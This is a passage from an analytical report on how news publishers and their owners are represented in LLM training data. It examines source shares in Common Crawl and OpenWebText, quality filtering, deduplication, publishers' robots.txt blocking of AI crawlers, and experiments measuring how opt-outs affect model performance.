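The Alliance emphasised the first column of figures, in which the publications' share rises almost a hundredfold from Common Crawl to OpenWebText2. The share is higher in OpenWebText2 because that dataset is much smaller. It contains fewer of the publications' URLs than Common Crawl does (336,515 against 558,541).

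The last column is more relevant to viewpoints. The 16 publications were fairly evenly represented in Common Crawl, but in the two Reddit-based datasets one publication supplied about two thirds of the group's URLs. Another had 10,664 URLs in Common Crawl and 8 in OpenWebText. Selecting "good" sources by popularity helped newspapers as a group but nearly eliminated some of them. The Alliance's interest in the outcome is less of a concern here because it was not trying to prove this point. The sample is still small, and URL counts are a rough substitute for amounts of text.

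In 2024, Ziff Davis, the owner of PCMag and CNET, published a similar study by its lead AI attorney and its chief technology officer. It found that major media companies supplied 0.44% of Common Crawl and 12.04% of OpenWebText2, according to *AI developers favor premium media content for training* (Price, 2024), an article for a publishers' trade body. Fifteen publishers accounted for nearly 10% of the URLs in a copy of OpenWebText, according to Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024). Unlike several competitors, Ziff Davis had no big licensing deal at the time, and it wanted the results partly for its own talks with AI companies.

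This is the closest to a count by owner, because it includes companies such as News Corp that run many outlets. That may partly explain why its figure for Common Crawl is over 20 times the Alliance's, although the two samples also differ in other ways. But the published totals combine the chosen companies and leave everyone else's text ungrouped, so nobody can calculate an owner-level HHI from them.

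The study also classified websites by Domain Authority, a score from the search-marketing company Moz that estimates how well a site will rank in search results, based largely on links. Sites with scores of 90 or more made up 39.4% of OpenWebText2, while over half the domains in Common Crawl scored below 10. Price treats a high score as a sign of quality, but an unreliable site can have many links and a careful local newspaper can have few.

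The Common Crawl figures are probably a better starting point for current models than the OpenWebText ones. Olmo 3 takes about three quarters of its pretraining text from Common Crawl, and datasets like OpenWebText are tiny by today's standards. The Ziff Davis paper argues that the older datasets still influence newer models. Even if they do, a small dataset would need to be repeated many times to give a few publishers anything like 12% of a modern corpus.

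### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a sample of the web, and its main crawl engineer described its coverage as "very, very small" in Baack (2024), *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI*. The non-profit therefore has to decide which sites to crawl more.

Web crawlers can use harmonic centrality to help decide how many pages to collect from each domain, with higher-scoring domains allowed more. The score is based on how few links separate a domain from the rest of the web. Each domain that links directly to a newspaper adds 1 to the newspaper's score, each domain two links away adds 1/2, each one three links away adds 1/3, and so on. A newspaper with direct links from 200 domains and another 5,000 domains two links away gets 200 + 2,500 = 2,700 points from them.

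The method favours established outlets over new or isolated ones. A link from a famous site especially helps a newspaper, because it brings the paper closer to every site that links to the famous one. Chain ownership gives little direct advantage. If 40 sister papers all link to each other, each gains at most 39 points, which is trivial on a web with many millions of domains.

The mix of broad subjects doesn't look badly skewed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took a random billion tokens from a 2025 crawl and found a mix of topics much like that of the million most-visited websites, except with less adult content. Their comparison doesn't show which newspapers are in the news portion, and coverage of a particular newspaper can be erratic. The Alliance's analysts looked for articles from the same publishers in crawls from different years. They found 1,319 from one publisher for May to July 2021,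 but only 16 for May and June 2023. Common Crawl had not crawled another publisher's domain in the later period. The analysts don't explain why, but an opt-out is one possible reason. An audit based on a single snapshot could easily miss a newspaper that is well represented in others.

### Which outlets do quality filters favour?

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, tested the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 on articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter, which the team rebuilt, gave higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages upvoted on Reddit. Articles tended to score higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The filter also gave similar scores to news from factually reliable and unreliable outlets.

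*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) still cites the study as evidence that developers' values enter models through such filters. But the filter in that study is out of date, and newer ones such as FineWeb-Edu may favour different sources.

Later research suggests that "quality" is largely a choice of subject and genre. Wettig and colleagues trained models on data with the same mix of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's selection, but without using the filter to choose individual pages. The mix alone delivered up to 84% of the filter's benefit. Quality filters could therefore exclude a local paper full of council reports simply because benchmarks rarely include questions about councils.

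Filters for offensive language may also skew a corpus. Parmar and colleagues found that pages about sensitive subjects such as war and protests were often high quality but also scored high for toxicity, and that most of them were news articles. A developer who removes pages with high toxicity scores may therefore lose some of the best reporting on political conflict, along with the views of the people quoted in it.

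Some developers are now trying to filter less aggressively. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, argue that selective filters like FineWeb-Edu narrow the range of a corpus. Their relaxed rules kept 87% of documents at a stage where the traditional rules would have kept 33%. But they relaxed the rules mainly to keep mathematics, science and code, and they measured diversity by topic. Neither they nor Wettig and colleagues report which news outlets gained or lost, so the effect of modern filters on particular publishers and their owners can only be inferred.

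### Deduplication can reduce concentration or hide it

In the worked example, deduplication nearly doubled the effective number of owners. How much it reduces chains' share of a real corpus depends on how the developer deduplicates.

Developers removing duplicates have to choose which copy to keep. The Olmo 3 team kept the newest, but Parmar and colleagues found that models scored higher on tests when trained on the oldest copies (an average of 60.5, against 58.9 for the newest). Keeping the oldest copy also makes it more likely that a syndicated story is credited to the paper that ran it first. Developers can also set the software to prefer certain sources, which would change the source credited but not the text. Grouping sources by owner avoids much of this confusion, because all the copies within a chain belong to the same owner.

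Another choice is how similar two pages must be to count as copies. Li and colleagues compare meaning as well as wording, which could catch a rewritten press release that ordinary deduplication would miss. It could also delete real variety, because two reporters who attend the same council meeting may write articles that the software scores as similar but that quote different people. Even among the most similar pairs, 28% of the matches that the team's method flagged were false, down from 37.5% with a simpler method. The team focused mostly on technical pages and templates such as salary calculators, so the error rate for news could be higher or lower.

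Finally, a developer can restore some of the weight that repeated text loses when duplicates are removed. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. They kept one document from each group of near-copies, recorded how many copies there had been, and used that number, together with signs of quality, to decide how often to repeat the document. This improved the models they trained. In the worked example, repeating every shared story as often as it originally appeared would lower the effective number of owners from 8.8 back to 4.9. A list of the unique pages in the corpus would not show this change, so auditors need to know how often the developer used each page in training.

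### The missing count by owner

Much of the data for an owner-level audit already exists. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides statistics by domain for 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with lists of URLs from three training corpora, including C4. Carragher and Carley have released owner labels for 9,761 news domains. An auditor could match the two by domain, add up each owner's tokens and calculate the HHI before and after filtering and deduplication.

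Traffic data give a rough idea of how much grouping outlets by owner raises the HHI. In Carragher and Carley's data, the HHI by owner was typically 1.3 times the HHI by outlet. This increase is much smaller than the twentyfold one in the worked example, mainly because a few large outlets already dominate traffic. Among the 42 countries with the best data, the median market had an effective number of 5.8 owners.

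Concentration in training text could be quite different from concentration in web traffic. Popular national sites should make up a smaller share of a corpus than of traffic, while chains with hundreds of little-read local sites could make up a larger share. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Some evidence suggests that counting by owner is worth the effort because counting by outlet misses something. Across 55 countries, journalists reported more pressure from owners where the largest owner had a bigger share of traffic (a correlation of 0.36), but concentration by outlet had no clear relationship with that pressure. This is only a correlation between countries, and it concerns newsrooms rather than models.

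The labels would need to be extended first, because they cover 70% of the traffic to the news domains in the researchers' list but only 29% of the domains, and small domains count for more in a corpus than in traffic. In Britain, the data include 54% of the corporate titles in a separate directory but only 9% of the independent titles. Ignoring unlabelled sites would probably overstate concentration, and treating each one as separately owned would understate it, so a careful audit would report both figures.

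Ownership also changes over time, and an article crawled in 2018 may come from a newspaper that has since been sold twice. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) accounts for this by recording the owners of US outlets month by month. It also assigns TV stations to the company that operates them, even if another company holds the licence. For companies that Wikipedia covers poorly, *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) links news sites in Europe and North America to their owners through domain registrations and company records.

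News agency reports would need a separate rule, because an Associated Press report should not count towards the owner of whichever newspaper's copy remains after deduplication.

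## Which publishers refuse AI crawlers?

News outlets that are popular, accurate and politically moderate are the most likely to refuse AI crawlers. Unreliable outlets and those at either political extreme mostly allow them. But counting websites overstates the number of separate decisions, because newspaper groups often set one rule for all their titles, and many small sites keep their software's default rule.

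### How common is blocking?

Surveys generally count a site as blocking a crawler if its robots.txt file disallows that crawler from the whole site. Most cover OpenAI's GPTBot, so it is the easiest crawler to compare across surveys. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most-visited websites and a separate list of 3,668 news outlets. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites. The IPTC tracks 502 news publishers around the world. Zyte, which sells web scraping, includes 100 newspapers in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) covers more than 3,000 news sites with good ratings for accuracy.

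| Sites checked | Date | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Million most-visited sites | August–September 2025 | 10.6% |
| 10,000 most popular sites | November 2026 | 16.8% |
| 3,668 news outlets of all kinds | September 2025 | 34.2% |
| 502 news publishers | 2026 | About 38% |
| 100 newspapers | 2026 | 51% |
| News sites with good accuracy ratings | May 2025 | 52.5% |

Small differences between these figures mean little because the counting rules vary. AnswerIndex, for example, first published a rate of 25.2%, then lowered it to 16.8% four days later when it removed 715 sites. It had counted those sites as blocking every crawler because their servers refused to show the robots.txt file, but under RFC 9309, a crawler may treat a file it can't get as if the site had no restrictions.

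The biggest outlets block more than the rest. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, from the PR software company BuzzStream, covered the 50 most-visited news sites each in the US and Britain. It found that 81% of the American sites and 77% of the British ones refused training crawlers, according to Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*. The two countries differed much more over Google-Extended, the setting that keeps text out of Gemini. Among the American sites, 58% used it to refuse, compared with only 29% of the British ones.

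Most of the increase came soon after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. That September, 23% of the accurate news sites in the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues blocked at least one AI crawler. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. An audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found a similar jump in the share of text restricted. Among the largest sources in three training corpora, news sites restricted 3% of their tokens in April 2023 and 45% a year later, according to *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits*.

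After that, publishers mainly added more crawlers to their block lists. The share of accurate news sites blocking GPTBot was 52.8% in May 2024 and 52.5% a year later, but the share blocking Anthropic's ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.2%. Publishers seem to react to specific news reports. In July 2024, a month after the press reported that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites that had given it partial access blocked it completely.

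### Accurate and inaccurate outlets

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), whose reviewers rate news sites for political bias and factual accuracy. They compared 3,299 working sites that MBFC considers accurate and credible with 672 that it considers unreliable, which they call misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. Misinformation sites were also more likely to have no robots.txt file, which leaves all their pages open to crawlers. When sites without the file are included, the figures are about 58% and 7%.

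Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who also used MBFC's ratings, found a similar pattern for GPTBot alone. In their data, 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting refused the crawler, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

The "reputable" group contains only pro-science sites and outlets at or near the political centre. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues left out everything that MBFC labels simply "Left" or "Right", even if it was accurate. Their 60% figure therefore covers accurate, moderate sites but not accurate, strongly partisan ones.

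A server can turn a crawler away whatever its robots.txt file says, so they also requested each homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites answered an ordinary request but refused one sent as ClaudeBot. For Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the 56 misinformation sites that turned away both, only one also refused both in robots.txt.

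The gap in robots.txt overstates the gap in actual access, at least for ClaudeBot. The study didn't examine the cause, but many owners of misinformation sites may not know that their servers block the crawler, since hosting and security companies often filter bots for their customers.

### The centre and the extremes

The most quoted political result comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's analysis of the MBFC outlets, in which 19.6% of left-leaning outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers measured lean in a second way, so the first result alone doesn't show that opt-outs will push training data to the right.

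| Measure of lean | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBFC's rating of the outlet | 19.6% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Politics of the people who share the site | 7.3% | 18.5% | 7.0% |

The second measure comes from a 2018 study by Ronald Robertson and colleagues, who linked Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and recorded which websites each party's voters shared. A site scores −1 if only Democrats shared it, +1 if only Republicans did, and 0 if equal proportions of each did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked about 15,200 of these sites and treated scores of 0.5 or more in either direction as hyperpartisan. At +0.5, a Republican is three times as likely as a Democrat to have shared the site.

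On both measures, the centre blocks far more than either side, but the results differ on whether the left blocks more than the right. One possible reason is that the Twitter list covers every sort of website, including those of churches and universities, which have less reason than newspapers to fear AI companies. Including them would lower all three rates and could hide a difference among news outlets. Also, if more of MBFC's right-leaning outlets have poor accuracy ratings, the 4.1% could partly reflect the low blocking rate of unreliable sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give separate rates for lean and for accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures whether accurate conservative outlets block less than accurate progressive ones.

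The safest reading is a contrast between the centre and the extremes, and this contrast seems to be recent. In September 2022, before OpenAI had announced GPTBot, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with one-sided audiences blocked Common Crawl's CCBot. The contrast therefore doesn't just reflect a long-standing habit of blocking crawlers among balanced sites.

### How much depends on the ratings and on popularity?

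Because both studies use MBFC, they don't independently confirm each other on accuracy. MBFC's ratings are human judgments and focus on English-language sites. A reviewer who thinks well of established newspapers might rate them as both more accurate and more neutral, and these newspapers also have lawyers and content to sell, which may make them more likely to refuse AI crawlers. The audience scores don't rely on MBFC, so they give the political result some separate support, but the accuracy result has no independent check.

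Popularity is a more serious problem, since popular sites block AI crawlers more often, whatever their content. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the top thousand websites blocked GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that sites on a list of the world's most popular domains were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites in the same country.

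Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that popularity alone doesn't explain why reputable sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. They compared the popularity of the blocking sites in each group and found that the two groups were similar only within roughly the top 10,000 websites. This is a weak test because it leaves out sites that don't block. A better test would compare blocking rates among equally popular sites, which their data allow on a small scale. Of the 14 misinformation sites in the top 10,000 that they could check, four (29%) blocked at least one AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, but half the rate for reputable ones. Fourteen sites are too few to prove much, but popularity probably explains only part of the gap.

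### Who decides?

Large publishers often decide for all their titles at once. In May 2026, Dow Jones began refusing all bots by default on all its consumer news sites, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and MarketWatch (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The *Journal* makes exceptions for more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, which pays the *Journal*'s parent company, News Corp.

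Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers have a default ban like this. News Corp owns many of them, including *The Australian* and the *Herald Sun* in Australia and *The Times* and *The Sun* in Britain. These four papers share a policy on bots despite having very different readers.

Local newspaper chains also restrict crawling. heise's *Fighting AI training* reports that 382 news sites restricted the Internet Archive in May 2026, up by more than half since January, and that most were regional papers from five large US groups. The count comes from Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. The Archive, the non-profit behind the Wayback Machine, isn't an AI company, but publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from it, as Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) explains.

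The study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues contains another example, though they don't point it out. The three strictest sites in their sample, which each refuse 54 AI crawlers, belong to the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, its sister paper in northwest Arkansas and the *Chattanooga Times Free Press*. WEHCO Media owns all three papers.

Suppose a survey covers 1,000 newspapers in 20 chains of 50, and each chain applies one rule to all its papers. The survey then covers only 20 decisions, and the blocking rate moves by five percentage points if one chain changes its rule. Neither of the two main studies groups its sites by owner, so their results are probably less certain than samples of more than 3,000 sites would suggest.

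Consolidation can also change which newspapers opt out. If a chain with a strict policy against AI crawlers buys a regional newspaper, the paper's future reports could disappear from AI crawls even though nobody in its newsroom made that choice. A new owner that wants to be visible in chatbots could instead open a previously blocked paper to crawlers.

On the wider web, a software company often decides whether a site refuses AI crawlers. Lawenda matched opt-outs to the standard files that website platforms and hosting companies supply, and found that these defaults produced between 15% and 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country. The highest figure is for Czechia, where in August or September 2026 the online shop platform Shoptet added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but refuses AI training. Without Shoptet's template, the share of Czech sites that opt out would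 fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

Few site owners change the default setting, whether it refuses AI crawlers or allows them. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops refuse AI crawlers, as do 95% of shops on IdoSell, a Polish platform that blocks them unless the shop owner objects. Squarespace offers a similar setting but leaves it off by default, and 0.19% of its sites in the five countries use it.

These figures mostly cover shops and other small sites, so they don't show that software companies make as many as 78% of newspapers' decisions about AI crawlers. Only 21 of the 502 publishers in IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* use the type of line that Shoptet adds. Platform defaults could still affect small independent papers that rent their websites, but Lawenda didn't examine news sites separately.

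National law may also influence who blocks. Thunderbit, which sells scraping software, reported in 2026 that 88% of German news sites and 80% of French ones blocked AI crawlers, while no Russian ones did, and attributed the differences mainly to law. The sites all came from the world's top 10,000, so the sample for each country must be small. EU law requires AI developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs. But the same law covers every German website, and Lawenda found that only 0.70% opt out, the lowest rate of the five countries. The law may give publishers with legal departments a good reason to block, but it evidently doesn't lead most website owners to do so.

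### Do review sites block?

None of these surveys gives a rate for product-review sites. The nearest category in most of them is shops, which rarely block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4.0% of shopping sites refused GPTBot. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), the blocking rate was below 10% for top retailers and just below 60% for the top 500 news sites.

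A review site is a poor match for a shop, however, because it makes its money from its text. Many review sites also belong to magazine companies, which have started to block bots aggressively. At the start of 2026, People Inc., which owns The Spruce, switched to blocking unknown bots at its servers, which is much harder to get around than robots.txt. It went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000, according to Deck.

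Most crawlers therefore can't access a vacuum cleaner review on The Spruce, but they can probably access the manufacturer's page for the same machine. If the other large review publishers did the same as The Spruce's owner, a larger share of the product advice in new crawls would come from sellers and small affiliate sites. One company's policy doesn't establish that this is happening.

### Do crawlers obey?

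The large AI companies' crawlers mostly seem to obey robots.txt, though the evidence is patchy. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Taein Kim and colleagues tested bots against three rules, ranging from a request to slow down to a complete ban. They measured compliance with the ban as the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt itself. A bot that reads the file and leaves scores 1, while one that reads it once and then takes nine articles scores 0.1.

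Kim's team found that bots were less likely to obey stricter robots.txt rules, which matters to publishers because nearly all of those that name an AI crawler ban it completely. Search-marketing crawlers complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, but individual bots varied a lot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite this study and another as showing that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues instead describe the compliance in Kim's study as moderate and attribute some of the violations to impostors, since any bot can use GPTBot's name.

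Lawenda's data offer indirect evidence that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, generally stays away when asked. In a random sample of Slovak sites, 0.35% of those in Common Crawl's recent records blocked CCBot, compared with 2.75% of those missing from the records. Surveys based on Common Crawl's own list of websites therefore miss many refusals, about a third of them in Slovakia. US publishers still object to the crawling, and in June 2026 they told Common Crawl to stop and to delete its archive (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

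ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI traffic for publishers, found that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher sites in 30 days, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). That share is about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 per site per day. RFC 9309 allows a crawler to rely on a saved copy of robots.txt for 24 hours, so the crawlers could have made this few requests and still obeyed the file on every site. Some of the sites may also have allowed the crawlers in.

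Other bots do break the rules. Deck reports that Perplexity has used undeclared crawlers to get around robots.txt. Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, describes a small California newsroom that found AI bots ignoring its robots.txt file and had to block them another way. Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* plays down such cases, saying the offenders are usually small, but the company sells tools for managing bots and encourages publishers to use robots.txt more.

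Even if AI companies' crawlers obey a publisher's opt-out, its text can still reach a model by other routes. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, has pointed out that the four companies behind the new shared training opt-out haven't promised to stop buying data from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. Meta hasn't committed to the opt-out at all.

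## Have opt-outs changed what the corpora contain?

Opt-outs seem to have changed the newest web crawls more than the corpora that developers train on. Accurate and politically moderate sites supplied a smaller share of new crawl data in 2025 than in 2020, a drop about as large as their blocking could cause. But training corpora also include years of older crawls, and copies of some withheld text remain on other websites. When researchers trained small models with and without the withheld text, general test scores hardly differed. The researchers didn't test whether the models' viewpoints differed.

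### From a block to a missing page

A line in robots.txt removes text from a crawl only if the crawler would otherwise have fetched the page. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, sites missing from Common Crawl's recent records were far more likely than recorded sites to block its crawler, which gives some reason to think that blocks do keep text out. Opt-outs that didn't name that crawler were about equally common among missing and recorded sites, at 2.59% and 2.03%. The missing sites were therefore not much warier of AI in general, so the block itself probably kept many of them out.

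Common Crawl runs a separate news crawl, CC-News, which finds articles through publishers' feeds and sitemaps. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) extracted 1.36 billion articles from it, covering August 2016 to April 2026. The archive gained 11.6 million articles in an average month and 18.1 million at its peak in November 2022. The monthly count dropped noticeably from about mid-2023, around the time many publishers began blocking AI crawlers.

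Lazzaroni and colleagues didn't compare each site's rules with its number of articles, so they don't claim that blocking caused the drop. They warn, however, that the archive may now underrepresent outlets that block. Their index could help settle the question. If articles from the blocking outlets stopped in late 2023 while other outlets' articles continued, opt-outs would be the likely cause.

Any comparison over time also has to allow for changes in the crawl itself, as *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out.

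### FineWeb in 2020 and 2025

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared a FineWeb release from 2020 with one from 2025, each with more than 170 billion tokens. As in their study of blocking, they used Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) ratings of news outlets and scores based on which party's voters shared a site.

The last column below is a rough calculation from their blocking rates. It assumes that each group lost text in proportion to the share of its sites that blocked GPTBot in 2025, and that nothing else changed.

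| Source of the text | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2025 if only blocking had changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets that MBFC rates high for factual reporting | 0.46% | 0.26% | 0.23% |
| Hyperpartisan left outlets, by MBFC's ratings | 18.9% | 22.4% | 25.5% |
| Hyperpartisan right outlets, by MBFC's ratings | 19.3% | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| All hyperpartisan sites, by audience | 27.7% | 31.0% | 30.4% |

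The last row is based on the shares of sites that blocked GPTBot, about 7% of hyperpartisan sites and 18.5% of balanced ones. If the 2020 text is counted as 100 units, removing those shares would reduce the hyperpartisan sites' text from 27.7 units to 25.8 and the balanced sites' text from 72.3 to 58.9. Hyperpartisan sites would then account for 30.4% of the remaining text (25.8 / 84.7).

Opt-outs were therefore common enough to account for nearly all of these changes, but that doesn't prove they caused them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explicitly avoid inferring a cause for the rise in the last row. The pandemic and the US presidential election in 2020 may have changed what every kind of site published, and some outlets closed or put up paywalls over the next five years. More than half of the period also came before OpenAI announced GPTBot. Yearly figures would help identify the cause, because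 a shift caused by AI opt-outs should begin in 2023.

The paper doesn't clearly state what each percentage is a share of. The first row is probably a share of all the text in FineWeb, but the next two rows can't be. If they were, hyperpartisan news outlets would have supplied 38% of FineWeb in 2020, yet news articles of every kind made up only 9% of the cleaned Common Crawl corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted. Those two rows, and probably the last one, are more likely to be shares of the text from sites that had a rating. The figures therefore don't show that nearly a third of a model's training text is partisan.

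"Hyperpartisan" is also a misleading name for some of the sites in the last row. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took five million sentences from each group and looked for pairs of words that appeared together unusually often. On the left, these included "Yale" with "student", "NIH" (the US medical research agency) with "grants", and "women" with "abortion". On the right, they included "Jesus" with "God" and "Fox" with "News". Part of the increase may therefore come from university pages and sermons, which have a point of view but aren't the campaign material the label suggests.

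The paper's discussion section reports much larger changes after 2023, with text from sites with left-wing audiences rising by 54.6%, text from sites with right-wing audiences rising by 43.5%, and text from balanced sites falling by 11.3%. The last row of the table implies a rise of only about 12% for hyperpartisan sites and a fall of less than 5% for balanced ones.

If the three groups make up all the rated text, the larger changes imply that hyperpartisan sites supplied 17% to 21% of it before 2023, well below the 27.7% reported for 2020. Both sets of figures could be right if the earlier period includes many crawls from before 2020, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The smaller changes are safer to use because the paper gives the shares they are based on.

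Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no sign that the withdrawals had lowered the corpus's educational quality. The share of FineWeb that scored well enough to enter FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset, rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. But the corpus could lose local reporting without any change in that score.

### Training models with and without the withheld text

The best evidence on how opt-outs affect models comes from Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They compared models trained on all of FineWeb-Edu with models trained only on text from sites that hadn't opted out. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap.

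The filtered corpus excludes every document from sites whose robots.txt files, as of January 2025, refused all crawlers or any crawler on a list of AI crawlers. A site that refused only Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, therefore lost all its pages. Filtering removed 8% of the tokens. The shares of news articles and of science and technology pages fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the mix of topics and formats otherwise changed little.

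They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered corpus to simulate the whole news industry opting out. This took out about another 4% of the tokens.

| Training text | Average score on ten general tests | Score on questions about *New York Times* articles |
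|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Without sites that had opted out | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 27.3 |

The averages on the general tests are practically the same. The filtered model's small lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, which measures how well a model identifies what a pronoun refers to. Without it, the unfiltered model is slightly ahead, 41.4 to 41.1.

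A second set of tests, called Pinocchio, showed larger differences. The filtered model was worse at answering questions about facts from tables, lists and databases, and at resisting claims altered to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. That is plausible, but their filter also removed medical and scientific sites, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of newspapers. Removing the remaining news publishers didn't lower scores on facts that change over time or on political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, where news should have helped most.

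They also took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the withheld text from one subject. Medical text raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. News text raised the score on changing facts from 52.8 to 54.1 but slightly lowered the score on questions based on Reuters articles. In a shorter version of the experiment, medical text raised the changing-facts score as much as news did, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

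The amounts of text help explain this. The withheld news was about 1 billion tokens from ten sites, including the BBC, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. The withheld medical text was about 10 billion tokens. The filtered corpus had 4.5 trillion tokens, so adding the news back increased it by only about 0.02%.

The models were also too small to show much about what larger ones would lose. All three scored between 20% and 21% on a common-sense test with five possible answers per question, about what guessing would score. They did little better on the questions about *New York Times* articles, where guessing would score 25%. With 1,000 questions, the fall from 28.9% to 27.5% could easily be chance, though Fan and colleagues treat it as a real loss of knowledge. They acknowledge that larger models memorise more and that the gap might grow with size.

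### How copies soften the loss

Fan and colleagues think removing the news publishers had so little effect because the same facts remained elsewhere, often in republished articles. They measured republication by searching for documents that shared 50 consecutive words or word pieces with a page from *The New York Times*. Such matches appeared in 0.354% of documents in the unfiltered corpus and 0.267% after filtering, about three quarters of the original rate.

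One match was a blog's copy of an article about a quantum computing laboratory that Google was setting up with a NASA-linked group. Another was a British entertainment site's long quotation from a billionaire's opinion piece on nature conservation. Neither site had opted out. But a match may be only a quotation, so the matches don't prove that three quarters of the newspaper's articles survived. A match can also arise because both sites printed the same agency report.

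Republication probably protects some reporting from opt-outs much better than the rest. People copy national news and striking opinion pieces, but few bloggers would repost a report on a council's housing vote. Even if thirty local papers ran that report, the corpora would lose all thirty copies if one company owned the papers and blocked AI crawlers on every site.

The order of deduplication and opt-out filtering also affects which articles remain. Suppose a blog has copied an article from a newspaper that has opted out. If deduplication keeps only the newspaper's copy, and the developer then removes sites that have opted out, no copy remains. Removing those sites first would have saved the blog's copy. A new crawl that respects opt-outs would also keep the blog's copy, because it would never fetch the newspaper's. FineWeb-Edu was already partly deduplicated when Fan and colleagues filtered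 it, so their experiment may slightly overstate what a new crawl would lose.

### Why knowledge tests can't settle the question of viewpoints

All of these tests have right answers, but there is often no right answer when viewpoints differ. If a newspaper and a local campaigner's blog both give the date and result of a council vote on new housing, and the number of homes, a model trained on either can answer factual questions about the vote. But the newspaper might quote a family waiting for a home and a neighbour worried about traffic, while the blog quotes only the neighbour. If the newspaper opts out, the model's test score stays the same, but the training data loses the family's side of the argument.

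PolitiFact questions don't solve this problem, because they are about whether a claim is true, not which considerations matter. A suitable test would give both models contested questions and compare their positions, arguments and wording. Fan and colleagues already had the right pair of models, although models that small might not give coherent enough answers.

The small change in the mix of text doesn't settle the matter either. Fan and colleagues sorted documents by topic and format, so a balanced report and a one-sided report on the same vote would fall into the same category. The modest shift from news to personal blogs is consistent with a loss of edited reporting that quotes several sides.

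### Applying current opt-outs to old crawls

Common Crawl follows a site's rules at the time of the crawl, so a site that opted out in 2024 may still have ten years of pages in the archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages in FineWeb-Edu from the million most-visited sites. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025.

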